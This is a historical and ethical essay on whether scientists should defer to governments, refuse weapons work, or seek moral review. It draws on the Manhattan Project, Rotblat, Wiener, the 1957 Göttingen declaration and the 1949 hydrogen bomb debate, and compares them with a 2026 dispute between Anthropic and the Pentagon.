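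Oppenheimer could have answered that the government had asked for his opinion and not Szilard's, but if only invited scientists have standing to advise, an official can avoid objections by not inviting anyone likely to object.

In another interview, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Teller remembered Oppenheimer's reason differently: "We know too little about that." This is a better reason for caution, since the petitioners knew little about the state of the war. But Groves's rules had caused much of their ignorance, and it was still reasonable for them to appeal to Truman, because the appeal left the decision with him and he could weigh their arguments against whatever else he knew.

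After the war Oppenheimer still doubted that scientists could do much about the uses of their work. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer (1948) said that physicists had "known sin" by making atomic weapons, but also that a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigour of science. He thought that taking responsibility for the fruits of science had achieved little in the past, and at worst had served as a screen for the "corrupt intrusion" of scientists into fields they knew nothing about. Experiments and colleagues quickly expose physicists' mistakes, but mistakes about how to secure peace can go unnoticed for a long time.

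Physicists can't run experiments to settle political questions, so they have good reason to be less confident about politics than about physics. But politicians can't run those experiments either. Scientists who bring a political argument to an official should expect the official to judge it on its merits, and not to give it extra weight because they have a Nobel Prize.

### Leaving it to the people

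Teller (1945) gave his reasons for staying out of the matter in a letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He wrote that the "accident" of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give the scientists "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". That responsibility, he argued, must pass to "the people as a whole", which could happen only if they knew the facts. He therefore felt entitled to press only for an end to secrecy about the broad issues, which he understood would come as soon as the military situation allowed.

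The correct date of the letter is 2 July, though it also appears in print with the date 4 July. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, cites a copy in Oppenheimer's papers dated 2 July, and Teller gave the same date in 1983. The later date probably comes from Szilard's cover letter of 4 July, which appeared alongside Teller's reply in the 1983 article.

Teller insisted that he had written his reply several days after receiving Szilard's letter, despite the dates. A simpler explanation for the dates is that he was replying to a conversation with Szilard. His letter begins by mentioning "our discussion" and never refers to a petition, and he told Oppenheimer in a note that he had seen Szilard in Chicago. If so, Teller had already decided to do nothing when the petition arrived. He also told Oppenheimer that he believed his reply agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least on the main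 points. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that the two men had never disagreed on the matter. Teller's later story that Oppenheimer talked him out of his better instincts may therefore present him a little too favorably.

Whatever his motives, Teller had noticed that voters can't hold officials to account for a decision they don't know about, a problem that the case for deferring to elected government tends to overlook. In July 1945 the American public could not take on the responsibility he wanted to give it, because the bomb was secret and the government would already have used it by the time the secrecy lifted. Szilard, unlike Teller, had concluded that this secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility.

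Defenders of deference can reply that accountability often comes later. Governments keep invasion plans secret too, and voters judge the results. Truman, who became president only because Roosevelt died, faced the voters in 1948 and won. This accountability is real, but it comes too late to affect the decision, and it works poorly if the government keeps the objections secret along with the weapon. The petition remained classified until 1958, so in 1948 voters could not read what the president's own scientists had asked him to do.

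Teller's letter explained why the bomb's makers should have no voice in how it was used, but it also gave his own opinion on the question. He thought that agreements couldn't outlaw any single weapon and that the only hope was to get rid of war. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for convincing people that the next war would be fatal.

Teller did accept quitting as a form of dissent. If Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, he wrote, "I should quit working. I hardly think that I should start protesting." (Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working", but the other printed texts have "quit", and only "quit" makes sense, because Teller had written shortly before that duty could keep him out of such work.) He admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not out of duty, and he doubted that any amount of protest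 would "save our souls".

Quitting can put more pressure on a government than protest does, though it appeals to people who worry about meddling because they withdraw only their own help and claim no say over anyone else's. The resignation of a physicist whom the project can't replace might delay the weapon, whereas a petition takes nothing away from a president. Teller was ruling out petitions but permitting resignation, the stronger act. And a scientist who leaves without explaining why gives officials no argument to consider. By July the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, so if its scientists had quietly quit, Truman would still have had the weapon but would have faced one fewer objection to it.

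By 1983 Teller had changed his mind about staying silent. He thought that scientists' political opinions deserved no special weight, but that scientists shouldn't stay out of public debates merely because they were scientists. He thought they had an obligation to speak when a decision involved technical matters, and wrote that he had failed his first test of this obligation at Los Alamos.

### Discovery, payment and blame

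Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, argued that society should not hold scientists responsible for what others do with their discoveries. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," he told *Time* in 1948. "He put the facts there." He gave a more careful reason in an essay that year, "Scientists and Social Responsibility". Understanding nature takes people's utmost capacity, he wrote, so they can "dare to accept no handicaps" (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*). He feared that scientists who had to answer for every possible use of a result would no longer be free to follow the evidence.

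The philosopher Heather Douglas identifies two arguments for this view and rejects both. The stronger is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, which almost nobody believes. The weaker is that responsibility for consequences would burden science so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. Douglas replies that scientists already carry some of this burden. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists had to consider whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

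Jalloh defends a narrower reading, in which moral and political values have no place in judging whether a theory is true, but scientists may choose to take on wider responsibilities. This reading fits Bridgman's life better. In 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the planned bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, worried that scientists hadn't done everything they could to rule out an explosion of the ocean. He mainly feared that the public might learn of the risk afterwards and turn against science. The loss of the ocean mattered less to him, since it "would not very much affect a world of dead men". In 1955 he signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, an appeal for peace in the face of the hydrogen bomb.

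Even if Bridgman was right about discovery, his argument doesn't apply to much of the Manhattan Project's work. Uranium's ability to split is a fact of nature, but people designed the bomb for a purpose they knew. Bridgman was one of them. He volunteered for war work, measured how uranium behaved under pressures of up to 100,000 atmospheres, and tested plutonium in the spring of 1945. Jalloh concludes that this kind of work contributed directly to the design of implosion bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

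His views also fit poorly with the position that scientists should defer to governments. He distrusted government money and considered the scientist "the enemy of all authoritarianism". His wish to free scientists from blame gives them no reason to stay silent as citizens.

Bridgman thought that paying him for his work during the First World War entitled the Navy only to what he had agreed to. After his service, a Navy captain asked him to swear an oath of secrecy. Bridgman had already signed a pledge, and he accepted that the Navy could ask for one while he worked for it. But he objected to having to swear again after he had left, writing that a gentleman doesn't expect anyone to ask for his word of honour twice.

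Paying for research seems to give a government ownership of the work, but not the right to stop scientists from saying how it should be used. Szilard had signed over his inventions and agreed to follow the rules on secrecy, so he had no right to take the bomb back or publish its design. He could still give his opinion on how the government should use it. His petition, addressed to the head of the government that had paid for the work, warned against misusing the bomb without claiming ownership of it.

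Payment for past work does not create a duty to keep working. A contract can require notice before someone leaves, and a country at war can conscript people, but neither depends on who owns the finished weapon.

### The argument in 2026

In February 2026, the Trump administration blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The dispute led several people to restate the case for deference to elected government, this time against a company.

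An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argued that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear responsibility for the use of force and answer to voters, while contractors do not. American companies had supplied radar, jet engines, GPS and food services without getting a veto over how the military used them. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told his industry to leave such decisions "in the hands of the people". According to Fortune (2026), he said that anyone who wanted defence companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with wanted a "corporatocracy". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to letting one company control the military's rules and policies.

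This argument is stronger against a company than it was against Szilard. He and the other petitioners could only ask, whereas a company that writes limits into a contract has some control over what the military does. The objection applies even to a company's good decisions, because voters don't make them. A commentator in Fortune (2026) who admired Anthropic's stand still called the situation "upside down" for a democracy, because the company could change its mind about surveillance or weapons tomorrow.

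Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, answers that the dispute was a fairly ordinary disagreement about a purchase. The military decides what it wants to buy, and companies decide what they will sell. Robot makers, for instance, have pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. If the two sides can't agree, the military can buy from someone else. This is a good reply as long as another supplier exists. If a government has only one possible supplier, that company's refusal to sell comes close to a veto. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models.

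The comparison with earlier suppliers is weakened by a difference in who paid for the work. The Defense Department paid for GPS and ran it from the start, so the companies that built the satellites had nothing to withhold. Anthropic developed its models largely with private money and then sold access to them. The principle that work belongs to whoever pays for it therefore entitles the government only to what its contract provides, and the two sides were arguing about that contract.

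Elected leaders also may have had only a limited part in making the rules that the Pentagon was defending. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the government, not a vendor, was responsible for deciding what counts as lawful military use. But in a statement quoted in *“All Lawful Use” in an Age Where the Law Hasn’t Caught Up*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI. The same blogger points out that the main American rule on autonomy in weapons is a Defense Department directive, not a statute. Castro wants Congress to settle these questions, which would satisfy the demand for accountability much better than leaving them to the Pentagon or a company.

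Luckey's appeal to "the people" also has the same problem as Teller's. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks, and the public can't see what happens there.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a different argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, building on Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). This prediction is plausible, and a company would be foolish to ignore it. But Thompson's reasoning starts from the idea that might makes right between nations, and it would apply equally well to a dictatorship. It explains why a state might crush a rival power, but it doesn't show that citizens should want it to.

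Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who replied to Thompson, also responded to the charge that resisting an elected government is undemocratic. He argued that people may judge both how a decision is made and what it leads to, and that noticing a tension between the two isn't hypocrisy. That is right, though it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. The signers of the 1945 petition considered both, accepting that the decision was Truman's while telling him that one of his options would be wrong.

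### Two insiders

To test this view, suppose two engineers built a radar that detects people through walls. One knows that it often missed small children in trials and that nobody has told the minister. The other has no such information but thinks the police should never look inside people's homes.

The first engineer ought to speak, and the case for deference supports this, because a minister can't properly answer for a decision if her staff have hidden the main risk from her. The engineer should normally tell the minister first, since publishing the fault might show criminals how to avoid detection. If the minister already knows and is misleading parliament, the engineer has a much stronger case for going further, because the people who are supposed to hold the minister to account don't have the facts.

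*Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon*, a Talking Points Memo article that first appeared at The Conversation, argues that companies have a similar duty to warn. Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health, for example, became public only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, released it. The article adds that democracies have always relied on people in many separate jobs who can refuse, including officers who reject unlawful orders and engineers who decline to build something. This is a direct answer to the view that respect for elected government requires people to keep working.

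The second engineer has a weaker claim. If the policy is public, she can argue against it like anyone else, and her skill with radar doesn't entitle her to a greater say. If the radar is secret, her opinion matters more, because the citizens who would agree with her don't know about it. She should be able to tell the minister that she objects. But disagreement alone is a poor reason to reveal a secret, since almost every secret programme employs someone who disagrees with it.

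The signers of the July 1945 petition mostly offered Truman a moral argument and a forecast, rather than facts he didn't know. Teller later wrote in his memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, that the scientists should have worked out the technical changes needed to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent them to Truman. Wellerstein adds that nobody on the project put any technical effort into this. Such a plan would have drawn on knowledge that only insiders had, and it would have tested the panel's claim that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

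Amodei gave reasons of both kinds. In remarks broadcast in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), he said that current AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. A developer is well placed to know this, although the Pentagon could run its own tests. His objection to mass surveillance rested more on democratic values, where he had much less claim to special knowledge. But he could explain how much AI can learn about people from data the government can already legally collect, which Congress would need to know before changing the law.

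## The view that scientists should refuse the work

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because he no longer believed in building the bomb, almost seven months before Szilard's colleagues signed their final petition. He asked the government only for permission to go home. Even Teller, who disapproved of petitions, could accept quitting. Whether such a refusal succeeds depends on what the scientist wanted it to achieve.

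### Two reasons to refuse

Suppose only two engineers can calibrate a radar that detects people through walls, and both resign. A month later the ministry finds two replacements abroad, and the police start using the radar.

One engineer left because she didn't want to help the police watch families in their homes. The news upsets her, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to go. The other left to stop the radar. His plan has failed, and he might have stayed and argued for warrants if he had known about the replacements.

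The first engineer refused for reasons of conscience. Her refusal succeeds if she takes no further part in the work, even if nobody hears about it and someone else replaces her. The second refused in order to change what the government does, so his refusal succeeds only if the government abandons the project, delays it or accepts a limit it would otherwise have rejected. He therefore has to consider how easily the ministry can replace him, who will learn why he left, and whether he could do more by staying.

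Many people who refuse want both to stay out of the work and to affect what happens, and others often confuse these two reasons. Critics call a resignation pointless because the work went on, but that is no objection if the person only wanted to stay out of it. Admirers sometimes wrongly assume that a brave refusal must have changed something.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, who was Polish, realised in early 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*) that he had agonised over whether to work on one. He asked his former professor in Poland, who declined to advise him but said he would not do it himself. Then Germany overran Poland. Rotblat, by now in Liverpool, had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he proposed bomb research to James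 Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944.

That March, General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was sure of the meaning but not of the exact words, and in the interview he remembered Groves calling this only one of the purposes. The remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Niels Bohr also warned him about a nuclear arms race between East and West.

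Meanwhile Rotblat was becoming less afraid of a German bomb. He reasoned that if the Americans needed this long with all their money and factories, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. In October 1944, Chadwick told him that according to Allied intelligence the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat and expected trouble with the Americans. Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, had to approve the release, and he had a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had based this story on his trips to Santa Fe, where he had been helping a young woman in distress. Chadwick had approved the trips, but they broke a security rule. The agents had supplied dates and places, and Rotblat could prove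 that many of them were wrong.

De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it.

Rotblat later tried to explain why others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some were prepared to put off the debate until peace came, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience, but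 that they were a minority. Most, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the project and were "quite content" to let others decide what became of their work.

This is Rotblat's own impression, drawn partly from conversations long afterwards, and it may be a little harsh on his colleagues in 1944. Sherwin pointed out to him that Los Alamos learned only much later that the Germans had made no real progress towards a bomb, so Rotblat probably knew something that most of his colleagues didn't. But by May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had surrendered. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, finds that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to go on. She cites Richard Feynman, who said near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

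Rotblat's departure succeeded as a refusal of conscience, but it came late, after he had spent about five years working on the atomic bomb. He felt especially responsible because he believed he had started the British work on it. In *Retrospective*, an obituary, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

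The departure had no visible effect on the bomb project. Los Alamos could manage without one experimental physicist, and de Silva's order prevented the physicist's colleagues from learning from his example. In March 1945 the under secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was hesitant about using the bomb. According to the memo that Byers quotes, Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it. The two men agreed that the work would still need to continue after Germany's defeat ended the race.

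After the war, Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Any influence he had on governments came from decades of organising rather than from withholding his work in 1944.

### Wiener withholds a paper

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, spent part of the Second World War on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traces Wiener's later science of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, to that device. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed.

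*A Scientist Rebels*, a letter by Wiener (1947), begins with the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. The custom makes sense if sharing information is harmless, but Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to take responsibility for whom he told.

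Wiener knew who was asking and what the company was building, so holding him responsible for helping would differ from blaming scientists for every use of a discovery, which Bridgman had rightly resisted. A locksmith who teaches an evening class isn't responsible for every burglary in town, but if a man asks him how to open the front door of a particular house and he explains, he has helped with whatever happens next.

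He also made two less convincing forecasts. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use "practically certain", and that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Countries have since built thousands of nuclear missiles without firing one in war, and armed forces have used other guided missiles against ships, aircraft and tanks. His argument about responsibility holds despite these mistakes, but someone who expected missiles to have defensive uses could accept it and still send the paper.

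Wiener thought that the government's wartime secrecy restrictions on scientists would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" if they continued in peacetime. People who know only a fragment of a project can't judge what they are contributing to. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas, but he wouldn't accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Wiener did not expect to keep the paper from the company. It belonged to a government body, and he told the researcher to ask there. "I can only protest *pro forma*," he wrote. In *Pure Science*, an article in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and observed that Wiener recognised this himself.

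Fenwick was right about the missile, but Wiener had refused as a matter of conscience, and the paper's availability elsewhere didn't make it right for him to supply it. He did hope to raise the moral issue. He was glad that the paper was hard to get because this gave him an opportunity to do so, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make "their own independent decisions", whereas Rotblat had been forbidden to raise the issue with his colleagues.

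Wiener also said that he didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Withholding future work could have hindered the military more than withholding the old paper did, since nobody else had the results yet. The effect would have lasted only until another mathematician worked them out.

### The Göttingen declaration

In the mid-1950s, many of West Germany's leading nuclear physicists advised their government on atomic energy. Over wine in the evenings, Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, let them see that he wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons. They grew alarmed when he became defence minister in October 1956, fearing that the government might one day ask them to build a bomb and treat them as traitors if they refused. In November they wrote to Strauss privately that none of them would help produce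 nuclear weapons, and that they would speak out publicly if the government planned to acquire them. Strauss met them in January, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason.

On 5 April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the press that tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for battlefields, were just a further development of artillery. A week later, eighteen nuclear scientists published a declaration at Göttingen. They included Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had drafted it.

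*The Manifesto*, an English translation from the University of Göttingen, begins by correcting Adenauer. The signers wrote that each tactical weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that one hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, uninhabitable. They granted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but thought it unreliable in the long run. They made no proposals for the great powers, but argued that a small country like theirs would be safest if it voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons of every kind.

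The signers then said, in the translation of Bopp, Born and colleagues, that none of them "would be ready in any way to take part" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons. They added that they would keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

Adenauer could ignore the signers' appeal to give up nuclear weapons, but they also promised to stay out of the work whatever the government decided. In German, that promise opens with *jedenfalls*, "in any case".

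The Spectator (1957) reported that Adenauer hurried to a party meeting to insist that the scientists were meddling in things they didn't understand. Publicly he said that the question of how a small country should protect itself had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. That was a fair reply to the appeal, but scientists don't need expertise in foreign policy to decide what work they are willing to do.

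Adenauer soon changed his approach. Even conservative newspapers were praising the signers, and an election was five months away. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, describes how Adenauer received five of them on 17 April, talked for three-quarters of an hour, and had two generals explain the military balance on a world map. His spokesman then presented a joint statement drafted in advance. The scientists won some changes, which infuriated Strauss, but the final version left out their argument for giving up nuclear weapons. The government did repeat that it would not produce such weapons, and said that it therefore had no reason to ask German scientists to help develop them.

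Adenauer's party also recruited a physicist, Pascual Jordan, who had helped Born and Heisenberg develop quantum mechanics. Jordan attacked the declaration in a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000, and in return the party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates. He served four years in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, without making a speech.

The party had reason to worry. In May its executive discussed an unpublished poll in which 67 per cent of people opposed its position, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the party. (The pollsters had asked about stopping nuclear tests, not about arming West Germany.) But voters feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear weapons, and in September Adenauer won an absolute majority.

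On 25 March 1958 the Bundestag resolved to equip the armed forces with "the most modern weapons" so they could meet their NATO obligations. This cleared the way for nuclear arms. By 1963 West German units had short-range rockets that could carry American warheads, but they could fire these only if both governments agreed.

West Germany never built a bomb, and some people give the declaration part of the credit. The German Physical Society wrote in *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), an anniversary press release, that the debate the declaration started had contributed substantially to the government dropping its plans. Lorenz considers such claims a clear exaggeration and thinks the signers influenced government policy for a few months at most. In December 1956 Adenauer had told his cabinet that the country urgently needed tactical nuclear weapons. After the declaration, his government kept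 negotiating secretly with France and Italy about making bombs together, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958. The Americans didn't want an independent German bomb either.

Lorenz also argues that moral responsibility was only one of the signers' motives. In a scathing review of the book, the historian Elisabeth Kraus objected to his claim that career and status were hidden motives, and wrote that readers would learn little accurate information about the signers. She may be right about the motives, but the evidence on policy doesn't depend on them. Adenauer kept looking for a way to get nuclear weapons after he had reassured the scientists, and foreign governments stopped him. The declaration had a larger effect on public debate. It gave opposition parties and trade unions an argument with expert backing, and about 300,000 people attended rallies against nuclear weapons around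 Easter 1958.

The signers themselves were satisfied, because the government had promised not to ask them to do the one thing they refused to do. The declaration therefore worked as a refusal on grounds of conscience, and it required little sacrifice. Several signers later had to explain that nobody had asked them to build a bomb. West Germany never tried to build one, so it remains unknown whether it could have done so without them.

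The eighteen signers of the 1957 Göttingen Manifesto may not have separated themselves from weapons work as fully as they hoped. One of them, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, and that no government in a crisis would leave the plutonium unused. If he was right, the reactors that the signers promised to keep working on could one day have supplied the weapons they refused to make.

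### Whether refusal is futile or harmful

The usual objection to refusing, that someone else will do the work, has little force against a refusal made for reasons of conscience. A soldier ordered to join a firing squad has a reason not to shoot even if the officer can find another rifleman. But refusing can mean giving up a career and leaving colleagues short-handed without helping a single potential victim. Scientists in that position have to decide how much it matters to them not to take part.

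The objection that refusing makes no difference is much stronger against people who refuse in order to stop the work, though it depends on how many refuse. Suppose ten people can calibrate a radar and the ministry needs two. The radar will still work if eight resign, but not if a ninth does. Each of the first eight could truthfully have said that leaving would make no difference, but if they had all stayed for that reason, the ninth could not have stopped the work by resigning. People who refuse in order to stop the work therefore need others to join them, and they need others to know why they are refusing. The physicists who pledged in the 1980s to take no missile-defence money and the Google employees who protested against military work in 2018 both relied on numbers in this way.

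Refusal might also make things worse. If everyone with scruples leaves, the project falls to people who have none, and nobody inside is left to object. By July 1945 Rotblat was in England and could not help circulate Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had talked Teller out of circulating it. Another physicist willing to do so might have collected some signatures there.

This is a good reason to stay, but only for someone who will speak up. The colleagues who told Rotblat that the debate should wait for the test left themselves only three weeks between the test on 16 July and the bombing of Hiroshima. People absorbed in a hard problem may also stop asking what it is for, as Feynman regretted doing. Anyone who stays to object would do well to decide beforehand what would make them leave, and to tell somebody.

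The Göttingen signers partly avoided this choice. They refused to work on nuclear weapons but kept their positions in reactor research, where they could still hear what Strauss was planning. They could do this because the government also wanted their reactors, whereas a weapons designer at Los Alamos had no similar job in a related field.

Finally, scientists can't take back what they have already handed over. The United States kept Rotblat's measurements, and the government owned Wiener's paper. Under either justification, leaving early therefore achieves more than leaving late, but it is also harder to tell early on where the work will lead. Rotblat concluded that even pure research is soon applied, and he chose medicine so that he could decide how his own would be used. Even so, he wrote forty years later that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave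 any differently if the same situation arose again.

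## The view that use should pass a moral review

The second request in the July 1945 petition was that Truman weigh his moral responsibilities if Japan refused to surrender. This required very little of him, since he could have done it quickly and alone, and the signers gave him no standard for reaching a conclusion.

People who favour moral review want a procedure for judging how governments use research. They have to settle who examines a use, when, and by what standard, and whether an unfavourable finding stops the work or is only kept on file. Since 1949, four groups have answered these questions quite differently.

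| Arrangement | Who reviews | When | Standard | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Scientists and engineers appointed by the president | Before a crash programme to build the weapon | None agreed beforehand | None |
| Science Council of Japan, 2017 | Each university | Before research begins | "Appropriateness", technical and ethical | A university can block a project; the council can't |
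| German civil clauses | Often the researchers themselves | Usually before accepting a project | Civil or peaceful purpose | Varies, and often weak |
| American Psychological Association, 2008 and 2015 | Its members, then its council | Once, for a whole type of work | First the legality of the detention site, then a general ban | None over the Pentagon |

### Why a review might work better than a protest

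Suppose the ministry that owns a radar able to see through walls also has a permanent ethics panel. An engineer who objects to a new use no longer has to organise a petition and risk her job, because the panel's members are paid to look for objections. They can read secret test results that an outside protester would never see, and they examine every new use, including routine ones that nobody would protest. If the minister overrules them, there is a dated, written record of their reasons.

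A review can also come early, before anyone has built the factories, when a weapon is much easier to cancel. Szilard's petition and Rotblat's departure both came late.

A bad moral review could be worse than none. When a panel approves a project, the minister can use that approval to deflect criticism, and engineers with doubts may keep quiet because judging the ethics has become the panel's job.

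### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and within weeks several influential Americans wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy and fairly cheap form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose other members included Fermi, Rabi and Conant. The committee had been created by law and the president appointed its members, so they had official standing to advise the government.

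Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. They consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commission's intelligence staff and a senior State Department official, so they knew far more about the strategic situation than the Chicago petitioners had.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members were troubled by what the weapon could be used for. Adding deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering the bomb, and a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones could not be confined to military targets. They did not object to all nuclear weapons, and in the same report they asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

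All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, which they feared "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Russians built and used one, America could retaliate well enough with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but asked only that the president condemn it and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because a rival would have to test the weapon and America would probably detect the test.

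Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light* that a promise conditional on Soviet restraint implied that America would need the Super if the Russians built one. The majority thought it wouldn't, and neither group dealt with the disagreement. It is also hard to see how something evil in any light becomes acceptable because Moscow won't sign a pledge. Still, Fermi and Rabi's proposal was probably easier for a president to accept, since Truman could have tried it for a few months and then gone ahead with the Super if it failed.

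The committee had two days to decide and had not agreed on a moral standard. From early 1947 until September 1949 it had endorsed slower work on the Super, and its members never properly explained why they changed their minds. On 21 October Oppenheimer had thought it would be folly to oppose the weapon. He later said that Conant had influenced him, and several others also remembered Conant leading the opposition. Fermi and Rabi leaned towards building it on the Saturday but opposed it on the Sunday.

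Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who wanted the bomb, noticed the inconsistency. He pointed out in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive) that a panel with some of the same members had recommended research on thermonuclear reactions in June 1945. Recommending research is different from recommending a crash programme, so the two positions didn't quite contradict each other. But the verdict was easy to attack because it had changed over a weekend under the influence of one forceful member.

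The advice went first to the five commissioners, who split three to two against developing the weapon at that time. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), they explained that they normally took responsibility for decisions about new weapons but considered this one the president's. One of the three opponents was Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the government's official account of the atomic bomb. He admitted having no special competence in such questions and doubted that even the wisest person could predict what would happen. He therefore wanted an early review of any decision, and noted that the country could reverse a decision not to build more easily than one to go ahead at full speed. This seems a better argument for waiting than most of the committee's, because it holds even if the committee had misjudged the Russians.

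Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, gave Truman the most forceful reply to the moral case. He asked how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. Lee DuBridge, a member of the advisory committee and president of Caltech, answered this sort of argument. He wrote that he didn't need to show that the atomic bomb was moral, because a great step forward in weapons of terror could only worsen America's moral position, whatever it was. McMahon's comparison was fair, but it is equally an argument against using the 143 atomic bombs.

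The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) listed their military reasons and addressed morality in a single sentence, writing that these reasons "decisively outweigh the possible social, psychological and moral objections". They didn't say what the objections were or how they had weighed them. In January 1950 they added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for the sake of it, and that the blame for war's immorality belonged to whichever nation started it.

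By then Truman had barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super in public, after the *Washington Post* ran a story about it. He gave the question to a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson had asked Oppenheimer for his views and could not understand how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The committee met only twice. On 31 January 1950 its members recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

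In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950, Truman Library), Truman based the decision on his responsibility to ensure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. He mentioned neither the advisory committee nor its moral objections.

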